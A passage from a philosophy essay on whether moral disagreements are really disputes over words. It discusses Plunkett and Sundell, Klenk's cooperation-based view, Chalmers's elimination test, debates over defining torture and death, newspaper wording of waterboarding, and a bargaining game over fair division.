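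A third experiment, with 299 people, tested whether people are just reluctant to call an extraterrestrial mistaken. In it, an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter. Participants gave an average rating of 5.6 to the appropriateness of saying "No" and 5.2 to the claim that someone must be incorrect, not a significant difference. For the stabbing, the corresponding ratings were 5.1 and 3.7.

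Khoo and Knobe conclude that people recognise moral disagreements in which neither side has to be incorrect. This is some evidence against the verbal-dispute premise, since it suggests that two people can disagree even if their claims could both be true. But each person answered only one question, so nobody was observed giving both answers. The ratings for the extraterrestrial are also close to the midpoint of 4 and vary widely, so people seem to have been divided rather than convinced that both speakers could be right. Khoo and Knobe acknowledge that some participants may have answered from a theory about morality rather than their grasp of the word "wrong".

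When both speakers came from the same culture, people leaned towards thinking that one of them had to be mistaken. Most real arguments about abortion or eating meat are between people from the same culture.

The experiments also didn't test whether Jim and his opponent were arguing about a word. Khoo and Knobe say that their results are compatible with Plunkett and Sundell's account and with accounts on which the speakers' attitudes conflict. They suggest that people disagree when they make incompatible proposals to the others in the conversation. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree although neither has said anything true or false. Someone who calls an act wrong may similarly be proposing norms for everyone present to accept. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023), in *It's common sense*, likewise argue that people can disagree without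 conflicting beliefs, but neither their argument nor Khoo and Knobe's work favours words over attitudes as the source of the conflict.

### Negotiating a word for the wrong reasons

Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a genuine dispute about value. She rejects Sundell's (2016) claim that words such as "beautiful" and "tasty" are no more evaluative in their literal meaning than "tall" is, and that disputes about value involving these words are really negotiations over how to use them.

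To show that people can negotiate over an aesthetic word without having an aesthetic dispute, Marques imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a certain painter, though her work is exceptional. She seduces him, and he then writes that her painting is beautiful. He may be promoting a use of "beautiful" that suits his purposes and hers, but his reasons have nothing to do with the painting. The same could happen with a moral word, if an official insisted that some treatment of prisoners wasn't "torture" only to protect his job.

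Marques points out that two people can disagree about whether a painting is beautiful even if they have never met and have no common purpose that would require them to use "beautiful" in the same way. She cites experiments by Liao, McNally and Meskin which suggest that "beautiful" depends on fairly stable aesthetic standards. "Tall", by contrast, needs a new standard for each conversation.

Marques only conjectures that her conclusion extends beyond aesthetics. In *Negotiating Value*, Santos (2021) makes a related case about morality by comparing "torture" with "wrong". In a society that accepted torture, people could argue about which acts to call "torture" without raising the question of which acts are permissible. But an argument about whether to call waterboarding "wrong" raises a moral question in any society. Santos thinks the best explanation is that "wrong" is evaluative by its meaning.

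Plunkett and Sundell could accept that negotiating over a word isn't enough to make a dispute moral. The critic's case shows that people can defend a use of a word for bad or irrelevant reasons, and Plunkett and Sundell already allow for many motives. A negotiation over "wrong" would count as a moral dispute when the speakers care about which acts people should avoid and condemn. They could explain Santos's contrast by saying that we wouldn't translate a foreign word as "wrong" unless its speakers used it to guide conduct and assign blame. But if a word must have that role to mean "wrong", the role looks very much like part of its meaning. People who apply "wrong" to different acts would then still share some of its meaning.

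The claim that negotiation isn't necessary counts more against Sundell's bold thesis than against the argument Klenk needs. Plunkett and Sundell usually claim only that the analysis is plausible, and that is enough to block the inference from disagreement to shared meaning. But to *explain* a particular moral disagreement this way, the realist has to show that the people in it really are negotiating over a word.

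### Why speakers might share a meaning after all

Schroeter and colleagues think that speakers in moral and legal debates usually mean the same thing by a word, even when they apply it differently. In an example they take from Plunkett and Sundell, Anne says that waterboarding is torture because it inflicts severe suffering to punish or obtain information. Ben says that it isn't, because the pain doesn't reach the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a major bodily function.

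If Ben's habits of applying the word settled what he meant by it, he could hardly be wrong about torture. If he defined torture as giving candy to prisoners, he would be right whenever he called that torture. Schroeter and colleagues consider this absurd even from Ben's own point of view. If Ben is sincere, he knows that he could be mistaken. He might change his view if he learned what waterboarding is like and what it does to people's minds, and he would then think he had learned something about torture rather than changed what he meant by the word.

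They conclude that an interpreter should respect people's willingness to correct themselves, not just their current habits. Ben treats "torture" as a word for something that he and his community have been talking about all along and understand imperfectly. Sodoma (2023) notes that moral disagreements seem to give us reason to reconsider our views, and that people often assume this is because someone has made a mistake. That assumption is natural if the speakers are talking about the same thing.

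People need a shared meaning for some words more than for others. Little depends on whether "athlete" includes horses, so people can call Secretariat an athlete at a racecourse and leave him out when they compare famous human athletes. But soldiers, prison staff, victims and judges need "torture" to cover the same acts from one case to the next. Schroeter and colleagues argue that moral words are like legal ones, since someone who calls one lie wrong is committed to saying the same of similar lies.

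They also turn Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning against them. On the linguistic reading, Anne and Ben disagree about which definition of "torture" should play a certain role in moral and legal life. This requires them to have the same role in mind, but they probably differ about that too, for instance about how much human dignity or public security should count. If applying "torture" differently is evidence that they mean different things by it, then differing about the role is evidence that they have different roles in mind. They would then be talking past each other again, this time about definitions.

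The best reply is that Anne and Ben don't need matching descriptions of the job to disagree. Anne wants interrogators to stop waterboarding prisoners, Ben wants them to be free to continue, and each can see that they can't both have their way. Schroeter and colleagues require a stricter, logical conflict, and doubt that a weaker one would be easy to define. Even so, this looks like a real disagreement, though it is now about how to treat prisoners and no longer about the word "torture".

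Schroeter and colleagues defend shared meaning only as a default, and accept that some moral and legal disputes may be metalinguistic negotiations. Their argument is also weaker for Hare's missionary and cannibals than for Anne and Ben. It relies on people sharing a community that corrects its understanding of a word over time, and the missionary and the cannibals have never shared one. Where the argument succeeds, the charity premise is false, and the realist can answer the semantic challenge without the linguistic reading.

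### Chalmers's elimination test

In 2021 American senators argued about the meaning of "infrastructure". Democrats called measures on education, health and care for the elderly "soft infrastructure", and wanted to pass them along with money for roads and bridges. According to Schroeter and colleagues, Republicans fought over the word because they didn't want to argue directly against popular measures. Everyone knew the real question was whether to pass them. The argument about the word was a symptom of a political disagreement, and many arguments about moral words may likewise be symptoms of moral disagreements.

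In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a way to test whether a dispute is about words, which he calls the method of elimination. He introduces the problem with a story from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its side, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

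Often the meanings are harder to state, so Chalmers's method doesn't require anyone to define the disputed word:

1. Ban the word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this is part of the original dispute and isn't itself a matter of words.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it was, unless the language has simply run out of words for stating the disagreement.

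Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else about it. If so, once they stop using the word "planet", they can only dispute how astronomers should use it. But suppose two philosophers disagree about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they do. Without the phrase "free will", they may still disagree about whether such people would be morally responsible for their actions.

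As a rough guide, Chalmers counts a remaining disagreement as part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original the same way. But it doesn't count if it does so only by changing their view of how to use the word. For example, two people might settle the argument about Pluto by agreeing that astronomers should use words in whatever way is most useful to science, but that would settle only a question of usage.

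Chalmers's test separates the part of a dispute that concerns a word from the part that would remain without the word. It doesn't show whether the dispute matters, because he accepts that a verbal dispute in this sense can still be worth having, as the one over the FBI's definition of rape was.

### The definition of death

For most of history it seldom mattered whether "dead" referred to the heart, the lungs or the brain, because when one failed for good the others soon followed. Ventilators changed this because they can keep the blood supplied with oxygen, and so keep the heart beating, after the brain has permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. It gave two practical reasons: these patients placed a heavy burden on families and hospitals, and the old criteria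 could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that American states could adopt, followed in 1981. It counts a person as dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. But some patients who are brain-dead by doctors' standard tests still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls hormone release. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts such laws, set up a committee to revise the act. People disagreed about whether the hypothalamus should count, whether doctors need a family's consent to test for brain death, and whether the law should make exceptions for religious objectors, as New Jersey's does. The commission paused the work in 2023 without agreement.

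Suppose a doctor and a patient's family agree about her physical condition. Her heart is beating, she will never wake or breathe unaided, and her hypothalamus still works. The doctor says that she is dead, and the family says that she is alive. If we ban "dead" and "alive", along with relatives such as "corpse" and "kill", they may still disagree about:

- whether surgeons may take her heart for a transplant
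- whether the hospital may switch off the ventilator against the family's wishes
- whether her insurer must go on paying for her care
- whether her husband may remarry and her children may inherit
- whether her family owe her a funeral or a daily visit
- whether the person they knew still exists

Most of these questions are moral or legal, and the last is metaphysical, so the symptom objection is right that a serious disagreement can remain without the word. The questions can also have different answers. The bioethicists Robert Truog and Franklin Miller have argued that taking vital organs from some patients who are not dead can be ethical if they or their families consent. Someone else might agree that the patient is dead but think a hospital should respect a religious family's wish to keep the ventilator on. Two doctors who agreed about every item on the list, and differed only over whether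 to call her "dead", would be having a verbal dispute.

People can reason in either direction between whether surgeons may take a patient's heart and whether she is "dead". One doctor may think that the patient is dead and infer that surgeons may take her heart. Another may think that surgeons may take her heart and infer that the law should classify her as dead. The second doctor is choosing a definition to fit a moral conclusion, and the Harvard committee's reasons look similar. For the second doctor, the argument about "dead" is about how to use a word, and there is a separate moral disagreement behind it.

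Plunkett and Sundell can therefore answer the symptom objection by saying that both disagreements are real. People argue about the word because so much else depends on it. The rules allow surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead, and the laws on homicide and inheritance depend on death too. Anyone who changes the legal definition of death can change how several of these rules apply at once, without winning a separate argument about each.

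### Which disputes the linguistic reading fits

The test is much less useful for the most general moral words. Chalmers considers a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagreeing about which acts are right. If we ban "right", they can argue about what people ought to do. If we ban "ought" as well, they soon run out of words to express their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they may have reached "bedrock", a real rather than verbal disagreement that involves a concept too basic to explain in other terms.

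This is a problem for the linguistic reading as well. Bob and Chris, from Earth and its twin planet, are supposed to disagree about which concept should guide people's conduct. But "should" is one of the words the test would ban. If Bob uses it to mean that something would produce the most happiness, and Chris uses it to mean that Kant's principle requires it, they may both be right about which concept should guide conduct, and Hare's puzzle returns. One way out is that they share the meaning of "should", but then they might have shared the meaning of "right" in the first place. The other is that their plans for how people will live conflict, but then a realist still has to explain what their moral beliefs contribute.

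The linguistic reading fits best where a word has fairly definite descriptive content, people agree about the facts but not about which cases the word covers, and law or custom attaches consequences to it. "Torture", "rape" and "dead" are good examples. The slogan "Abortion is murder" can work similarly, by extending to abortion the condemnation that already attaches to murder. But people would still disagree about whether a woman may end her pregnancy if they didn't have the word "murder", and the linguistic reading doesn't explain that disagreement.

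The view that moral disputes are really about words doesn't fit disputes that depend on ordinary facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murderers. It also fits poorly with people who would take new evidence or a better argument as a reason to think they had been mistaken all along, probably including many neighbours who argue about meat. Hare's case of the missionary and the cannibals is harder to classify. They have no common tradition of correcting each other, which makes it easier to believe that they mean different things. But the word they disagree about is "good", and it is hard to say what they would be negotiating over without using that word or another just as basic.

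## The combined view: arguing over words in order to cooperate

Even where the linguistic reading fits, it doesn't explain why people put so much effort into arguing about a word. Klenk explains this effort by combining morality as cooperation (MAC) and concepts as tools (CAT) into what he calls the MAC-CAT view. On this view, people dispute the use of moral words in order to gain the benefits of cooperation. An argument about whether some practice is "torture" would then be a practical one about which use of the word best supports cooperation.

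Klenk thinks each hypothesis fills a gap in the other. According to morality as cooperation, people gain from having shared rules, but this hypothesis doesn't explain how people agree on those rules. The two farmers who fell out over the teenage son needed some way to agree on what counts as cheating, and arguing about the word is one way. According to concepts as tools, people argue about words because something depends on the outcome, but this hypothesis doesn't explain what they are trying to achieve. Klenk thinks they disagree about how best to cooperate.

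The two halves are less closely connected than this suggests. People also settle on rules by copying their neighbours, obeying a leader or punishing anyone who deviates, and Klenk calls the evidence that they do so by choosing words "rather thin and anecdotal". Plunkett and Sundell think people argue about words for different reasons. Some want to bear witness to the truth as they see it, with no hope of changing anything, while others want to promote a moral view without taking responsibility for stating it.

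Klenk could reply that a person's motive for arguing can differ from the function of such arguments. A politician might argue about a word to win an election, while the general habit of arguing about moral words persists because it helps people agree on rules. But this claim about why the habit persists doesn't follow from either hypothesis, so the combined view needs evidence beyond the evidence for its two parts.

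### What depends on the word "torture"

Klenk's main example is the word "torture", which Anne and Ben disagreed about when they argued over waterboarding. In waterboarding, interrogators tip a prisoner back, cover the face with a cloth and pour water over it, so the prisoner feels as if they are drowning.

Anne's definition follows the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* of 1984, which covers the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental", for purposes such as obtaining information or a confession. American criminal law also requires the pain or suffering to be severe, so much depends on what counts as severe. Plunkett and Sundell took Ben's much higher threshold, pain on the level of death or organ failure, from a US Department of Justice definition of August 2002. That definition also required purely mental suffering to cause harm lasting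 months or even years. Under it, a prisoner who was convinced he was drowning, but whose pain stayed below the threshold and who recovered within weeks, had not been tortured.

Other definitions of torture are broader than the UN's. *Convention against Torture*, a commentary from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, notes that the Inter-American convention of 1985 sets no minimum level of severity.

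Calling an act torture has serious legal consequences. Under the American statute, anyone who commits torture outside the United States can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, or sentenced to death if the victim dies. In international law, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, so once people agree that an act is torture, they can't then argue that an emergency made it acceptable. Americans had also punished foreigners for similar acts. *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010) notes that in 1947 a US military commission sentenced Masatoshi Sawamura to 30 years of hard labour for war crimes that included the water torture of American prisoners.

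This last case suggests what the benefit of cooperation might be, which Klenk doesn't specify for "torture". A shared understanding of what nobody may do to a prisoner could help each side in a war get its own soldiers back unharmed. It is less clear how two Americans who disagree about how to treat a suspected terrorist would both benefit from cooperating.

### Four ways to disagree about using a word

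Klenk classifies disputes over words by whether the parties agree on what will happen if people use the word in a certain way, and whether they agree that it should happen. He gives three classes in his main text and another possibility in a footnote. The examples below adapt them to waterboarding.

| Type of dispute | Agree on what the word will bring about? | Agree on whether that should happen? | Example |
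|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about effects | No | Yes | Both want waterboarding to stop. One thinks calling it "torture" will stop it, and the other thinks interrogators will carry on in secret. |
| Disagreement about ends | Yes | No | Both think the label will stop waterboarding, but only one wants it to stop. |
| "Futile" disagreement | No | No | One thinks the label will stop waterboarding and wants that. The other thinks it will only send interrogators to prison and doesn't want waterboarding to stop anyway. |
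| The case in the footnote | Yes | Yes | Both think the label will stop waterboarding and want it to stop, but one objects to using this word to do it. |

At first, it is hard to see why either person in the footnote's case would object to using the word, since both agree that it will bring about something good. If one of them objected because of a bad side effect, such as making "torture" a weaker word for worse acts, that would be another effect to agree or disagree about, so the dispute would belong in one of the other rows.

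A better reason is accuracy. The UN convention's preamble also says that nobody should suffer "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", which is a broader category. A lawyer might want waterboarding to stop, know that calling it "torture" would stop it, and still refuse to do so because she thinks it is cruel treatment that falls short of torture. Plunkett and Sundell say that someone who denies that waterboarding is torture conveys that it is unproblematic, but this lawyer would deny it without conveying that.

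Her objection resembles Rast's complaint that we should punish an act because it is torture, not call it torture because we want to punish it. Her objection deserves more than a footnote, because a realist would expect many people to care about a moral word's accuracy as well as its effects.

### What people actually argued

In 2007, Michael Mukasey, the nominee for US attorney general, declined to take a position on waterboarding when senators questioned him about it. The Harvard Crimson (2007) responded in an editorial that "Waterboarding is torture, and torture is inherently immoral," and concluded that the United States should never use it. The argument relies on readers already opposing torture, and uses the word "torture" to extend that opposition to waterboarding. Concepts as tools leads us to expect this kind of argument.

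It is harder to say which of Klenk's classes the dispute belongs to. The Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*, a memorandum of December 2004, quotes the president's statement that torture is "wrong no matter where it occurs", so the government also said it opposed torture. In Klenk's example, two parties agree about ends if both think all practices labelled "torture" should be banned. By that standard, the president and his critics agreed about ends, and their dispute would be only about effects. But the critics wanted to stop waterboarding, which his administration had authorised. They agreed on the general rule because each side had a different list of the acts it covered. If we ask instead whether they thought waterboarding should be allowed, they disagreed about ends.

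Other people defended waterboarding without arguing about the word "torture". Small Wars Journal's *Waterboarding is Torture... Period* (2007) was partly a reply to the television presenter Joe Scarborough, who had said that interrogators waterboarded the al-Qaeda leader Khalid Sheikh Mohammed "And he talked". Scarborough also guessed that 90 per cent of Americans would approve of waterboarding in a controlled setting. He was saying that waterboarding worked and that people would accept it, which he could have said whether or not it was torture.

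Mukasey said at his hearing that he didn't know what waterboarding involved. If that was true, he lacked ordinary information about the act, and his uncertainty fits none of Klenk's classes. Once in office, he still refused to call waterboarding illegal. Kanstroom writes in *On Waterboarding* that this raised the question of whether to weigh the "heinousness and cruelty" of an act against the information that interrogators might get from it. Kanstroom thinks that doing so would abandon a basic premise of human rights law, the inherent dignity of each person. Two people could agree about how much information waterboarding produces and still disagree about whether to weigh that information against the cruelty, so this looks like a disagreement about ends.

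Klenk could answer that these people also share more general ends. Nearly everyone in the argument wanted to prevent terrorist attacks, for example, and Scarborough's remark is partly a prediction about what would help. If one side thinks a ban would lead to deaths and the other thinks it wouldn't, they disagree about effects. But then the classification depends on how far ahead we look. The same two people disagree about ends if we ask whether waterboarding should stop, and about effects if we ask how to keep the country safe. Almost any disagreement about ends becomes one about effects if we describe the ends generally enough, so researchers would need to decide which consequences to ask about before they classify a dispute.

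The December 2004 memorandum also suggests a clearer example of a disagreement about effects. In it, the office revised its 2002 analysis of torture but added in a footnote that none of its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would change under the new standards. Suppose two opponents of harsh interrogation had argued beforehand about whether to campaign for a better definition. One expected a new definition to change what interrogators could do, and the other expected the lawyers to reach the same conclusions by different reasoning. The footnote would have supported the second. This dispute between allies fits Klenk's prediction well, but the arguments between opponents and defenders of waterboarding fit it less well.

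### How newspapers changed their wording

Desai and colleagues, a group of Harvard students, measured how the four American newspapers with the highest circulation described waterboarding. They searched the archives for the word and its older synonyms, such as "water cure", and found 668 relevant articles among 14,589 results. Coders recorded whether each article, in its own voice, called the practice torture or clearly implied that it was. An independent researcher recoded a sample, and the two sets of codes matched at least 83 per cent of the time in every category.

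| Newspaper | News articles treating it as torture, earlier period | News articles treating it as torture, later period |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 44 of 54 (1931–1999) | 2 of 143 (2002–2008) |
| Los Angeles Times | 26 of 27 (1935–2001) | 3 of 63 (2006–2008) |
| Wall Street Journal | Too few articles | 1 of 63 (2005–2008) |
| USA Today | No articles | 0 of 18 (2004–2008) |

One of the two later articles in the New York Times was about Chile, and the one in the Wall Street Journal was about East Germany. The New York Times usually wrote "harsh" in place of "torture".

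The wording also depended on which country was using the practice. Over the study period, the New York Times treated it as torture in 28 of 33 news articles about other countries, but in only 16 of 208 about the United States. For the Los Angeles Times, the figures were 21 of 23 and 9 of 79.

Desai and colleagues describe a sudden change in the press after nearly a century of agreement that waterboarding was torture, but their own figures don't show a century of agreement. Between 1901 and 1925, which includes reports of American soldiers using the "water cure" in the Philippines, the New York Times treated it as torture in only 10 of 84 articles. The newspaper seems to have been reluctant to use the word about Americans both then and after the later change. The study also counts several practices as waterboarding, including holding a person's head under water and forcing them to swallow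 water until their stomach swells, so some of the difference in wording may reflect what the interrogators did as well as who they were.

Clark Hoyt, the public editor of the New York Times, suggested instead that journalists were trying to stay neutral while the country argued about whether waterboarding was torture. Desai and colleagues reply that dropping a word after using it for decades is hardly neutral. According to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*, the New York Times called the study "misleading" because writers on its opinion pages had often used the word. But the study had reported this, finding that 11 of the newspaper's 20 editorials on the subject between 2005 and 2008 treated waterboarding as torture, and 6 more used words such as "inhuman".

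One example of the case in Klenk's footnote would be an editor who thought waterboarding was torture and wanted it to stop, but still kept the word "torture" out of news reports. This editor would agree with the campaigners about what effect the word would have and whether that effect would be good, but would think a news report was the wrong place to use it.

The counts are good evidence that people are more careful with a word when more depends on it, which supports the view of concepts as tools, but weaker evidence that they do this in order to cooperate. Using "torture" for what foreigners do and "harsh" for what one's own government does could come from loyalty to one's country, fear of losing readers or a wish to be fair to both sides. Curry counts loyalty to a group as a form of cooperation, but it isn't cooperation between the people who disagree about the word.

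### Why most disputes should be about effects

The main prediction of the combined view is that most of these disputes are about effects. Klenk's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People often argue about a moral word because using it has practical effects.
2. They don't have futile disagreements, in which they disagree both about what the effects will be and about whether those effects are desirable.
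3. So they disagree about one or the other.
4. People generally want the benefits of cooperation.
5. So they usually agree about which effects are desirable.
6. So they usually disagree about what the effects will be.

According to Klenk, we should expect a disagreement about effects unless we have reason to think that at least one party doesn't see a chance of mutual benefit.

The third step leaves out the case in the footnote, in which people agree about both. The fifth step is a bigger problem, because people who all want to cooperate may want different terms. For example, two business partners may both want to keep the business going but disagree about how to divide the profits. The prediction therefore holds only if people share fairly specific goals, not just a general wish to cooperate.

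Klenk rules out futile disagreements because he thinks arguing about a label makes sense only when people share expectations about what the label will lead to. If we agree that the law will punish whatever counts as torture, we have a reason to argue about what counts. He adds, citing Plunkett and Sundell, that such an argument wouldn't make much sense if we disagreed about what to do about torture.

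This reasoning rules out too much. If people must agree about what to do about torture before they can sensibly argue about the word, then Klenk's own example of a disagreement about ends makes no sense, because the people in it disagree about whether to ban torture. If they must also agree about what the label will lead to, disagreements about effects make no sense either, though Klenk expects these to be the most common. That would leave only the case in the footnote.

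A more plausible, weaker requirement is that each person must think something they care about depends on the word. But then futile disagreements can make sense too. In the table's example, one person thinks the label will stop waterboarding, and the other thinks it will send interrogators to prison. They disagree about both effects and ends, yet each has an excellent reason to argue.

They needn't expect to convince each other, either, just as the purists who argue about industrial music don't. Davies does say that arguing to reach consensus has little point once everyone knows that consensus is unlikely. This supports Klenk's expectation for people who are trying to agree and know that they can't, but many people in public arguments aren't trying to agree.

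However, Klenk doesn't need to rule out futile disagreements separately. People in a futile disagreement disagree about which effects are desirable, so if people usually agree about that, futile disagreements will be as rare as disagreements about ends. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on whether people in moral disputes share the relevant goals.

### What would count against the view

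Klenk, like Plunkett and Sundell, doesn't require people to see their own disputes this way. He even suggests that moral language may work better, or may only work, if people don't reflect on what it is for. This is plausible, since someone who said "Let's call it torture because that will help us cooperate" would persuade few people. But then we can't treat people's insistence that they are arguing about right and wrong as evidence against the view.

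Klenk proposes testing the view on anthropologists' detailed descriptions of moral conflicts. A researcher would ask whether the parties share values that correspond to mutually beneficial outcomes, and whether one can interpret their conflict as a negotiation over words about how to achieve those outcomes. The view would fail in a particular case if the disagreement turned out to be fundamentally moral. But a sympathetic reader can interpret almost any conflict as a negotiation over words, especially if the parties' own account of it doesn't count.

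A stricter test would change what people believe about the word's effects and see whether they keep arguing. Suppose researchers found people who disagreed about whether waterboarding is torture, and convinced them all that the law would treat interrogators the same way whatever waterboarding was called. If the dispute had been about the word's legal effects, most people should lose interest in it. Or suppose the researchers convinced everyone that the label would stop waterboarding. People who had disagreed only about whether it would do so should then agree about whether to use it. If people still disagreed, and said this was because they disagreed about whether waterboarding should stop, the dispute was about ends. If this happened in most of the moral disputes that researchers tested, the prediction would be false.

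The prediction could fail without refuting Klenk's main claim, which is only that realists have a new answer to the semantic challenge *if* morality as cooperation and concepts as tools are both true. He says he hasn't argued that many moral disagreements are linguistic, or defended either hypothesis substantially. His claim covers actual disagreements, not every dispute a philosopher might imagine, and it requires only some of them to be disputes over words. He believes the two hypotheses imply that most if not all of them are, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. He says the combined view remains a hypothesis until researchers have studied real cases.

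But Klenk also says we should start by assuming that each apparent moral disagreement is linguistic and expect it to be about effects. That advice needs more support than the official claim does. A single well-documented case would show that some moral disagreements are disputes over words about how to cooperate, but it would give us no reason to assume the same about the next disagreement.

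## Whether people in moral disputes share a goal

Klenk predicts that most disputes over moral words are about effects, because he assumes the people in them want roughly the same thing. He admits the assumption looks suspect, since moral disagreement seems to be "quite the opposite of common ground". He defends it with evidence from psychology and draws on anthropology to question how much fundamental moral disagreement there is.

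### The case for a shared goal

The psychological evidence comes from Tomasello, whose account of sympathy and fairness rests partly on experiments with small children. In 2006 he and Felix Warneken described one in which an adult repeatedly had minor difficulties, such as dropping a clothes peg out of reach. Nearly all the 18-month-olds they tested helped at least once, without being offered a reward.

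A 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and others came closer to a dispute. Pairs of three-year-olds had to pull together to bring a board within reach. One child then found three rewards at their end, while the other found one. The child with three usually handed one over, so that each had two. Children did this much less often if the rewards had already been lying there, or if each child had worked separately.

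Klenk concludes that people have an "extraordinary proclivity" for cooperation, and that it isn't far-fetched to suppose they share the aim of cooperating more. The experiments are good evidence that the wish to cooperate appears early. But the children who shared had done the same job, so they had little to disagree about. We can't tell what they would have thought fair if one had done most of the pulling.

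The anthropological argument is about what ethnographers can establish. In 1997 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that it is "difficult (at best)" to show that one has found a case of fundamental moral disagreement. Reporting that one people condemns what another accepts isn't enough, because the two peoples may understand the act differently or expect different consequences from it.

Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, contains a well-known candidate for a moral dispute in which people don't share a goal. According to Brandt, the Hopi accepted that chickens feel pain but didn't treat this as a reason not to hurt them. But he also recorded that most Hopi thought it wrong to make anything suffer if it had done no wrong, and that they believed animals have intentions. Perhaps the people who hurt chickens thought the chickens deserved it. If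 so, they agreed with most of Brandt's readers that one shouldn't hurt the innocent, but disagreed about whether a chicken can be guilty.

Klenk suggests testing the combined view against the work of the anthropologist Webb Keane, who gives a smaller example from the Indonesian island of Sumba. People there may take a damaged gift as a sign of the giver's bad intentions, while a Western visitor would assume the damage was accidental. A visitor who saw them blame the giver might wrongly conclude that they blame people for accidents.

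Moral disagreement is still common both within and between societies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little controversy about that. Moody-Adams questions how deep the disagreement goes, but her doubt applies to agreement as well. An ethnographer's report that is too thin to show that two peoples ultimately want different things is usually also too thin to show that they want the same thing. So her argument removes some of the evidence against Klenk's assumption without providing any for it. It also has less force for neighbours who argue about abortion, since they can question each other for as long as they like.

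### Dividing a pot of 4

Even people who certainly want to cooperate may disagree about how. Suppose Rosa and Tom finish a job on which Rosa did three quarters of the work. The client will pay them 4 in total once they agree on how to divide it. Rosa wants to divide it by work, which gives her 3 and Tom 1. Tom wants to divide it equally, which gives them 2 each. For simplicity, assume each must name one of these rules without knowing the other's choice, and they get nothing if they name different rules.

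| | Tom names the split by work | Tom names the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa names the split by work | Rosa 3, Tom 1 | Nothing for either |
| Rosa names the equal split | Nothing for either | Rosa 2, Tom 2 |

Agreement on either rule is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would get nothing. The same was true in the game about the neighbours with the fishing net, but they didn't care whether they met at the river or the lake, whereas Rosa and Tom prefer different equilibria.

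There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. For this to be stable, each player's two options must pay the same on average, since otherwise they would do better to stick with one of them. Let q be the chance that Tom accepts the split by work. Rosa then averages 3q if she presses for the split by work and 2(1 − q) if she names the equal split. The two are the same when

3q = 2(1 − q)

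which makes q equal to 2/5. Now let p be the chance that Rosa presses for the split by work. Tom averages p if he accepts it and 2(1 − p) if he holds out for equal shares, so

p = 2(1 − p)

and p is 2/3.

In this equilibrium, both players insist on their favourite rule with probability 2/3 × 3/5, or 6/15, and both give way with probability 1/3 × 2/5, or 2/15. They therefore fail to match 8 times in 15. Rosa averages 1.2 and Tom about 0.67. Each would do better under the rule they like less, since Rosa would reliably get 2 under Tom's favourite and Tom would reliably get 1 under Rosa's.

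Rosa and Tom both want to agree, and they know all the facts. Klenk makes an exception for people who don't see a chance of mutual benefit, but Rosa and Tom do see one. Suppose they argue in moral terms, and the client will pay out whatever division they both call "fair". Then they know what will result from calling either rule "fair", and they disagree about which result should happen. In Klenk's classification, this is a disagreement about ends.

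In the argument over waterboarding, one could turn a disagreement about goals into one about effects by appealing to a more general goal, such as preventing terrorist attacks. This does not work for Rosa and Tom. Their shared general goal is to agree on some division, and both rules achieve it equally well, so they have no question about means left to argue over.

Questions about effects could return if Rosa and Tom expected to work together again. Rosa might predict that equal pay would make them both lazy, and Tom might predict that he would lose motivation if he earned so little. Real arguments about fair pay are full of such predictions, and some people may care only about effects. But Rosa and Tom could settle all of these questions, find that both rules would work, and still have their original disagreement.

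### What Typists and Checkers thought was fair

DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Equity or equality?*, put people in a position much like Rosa and Tom's. Participants worked in pairs for a cash reward. The Typist transcribed three paragraphs, and the Checker transcribed one of the three, which the researchers picked at random. The pair earned the money if their versions of that paragraph matched. The Typist then chose between dividing the money equally and taking 75 per cent, in proportion to the work. Both participants rated how fair and how moral each rule was.

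The researchers ran three versions. The Statesman, Stony Brook University's student newspaper, reports that 90 people took part in the first, in an online session of about eight minutes. It also reports the Typists' choices in all three versions.

| Experiment | Paragraphs transcribed | Typists who took 75% | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typist 3, Checker 1 | 81% | Typists rated the split by work as fairer and more moral, and Checkers the equal split |
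| 2 | Typist 3, Checker 1 | 72% | After learning their roles, people shifted towards the rule that paid them more |
| 3 | One each | 22% | Typists no longer shifted in their own favour |

The second experiment is the most revealing because the researchers asked the same people about equality before and after they learned their roles. Their views changed within minutes, so their disagreement didn't simply come from longstanding differences in character or upbringing.

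In the third experiment, the two partners did equal work, so a Typist who took 75 per cent had no principle to justify it. Most Typists shared equally, like the three-year-olds who had pulled the board together. Self-interest seems to have influenced which respectable principle people chose when more than one was available, and to have had much less influence when there was only one. DeScioli told The Statesman, "It is not true that people always go with their self-interest." Even in the first experiment, nearly a fifth of the Typists gave up money they could easily have justified keeping.

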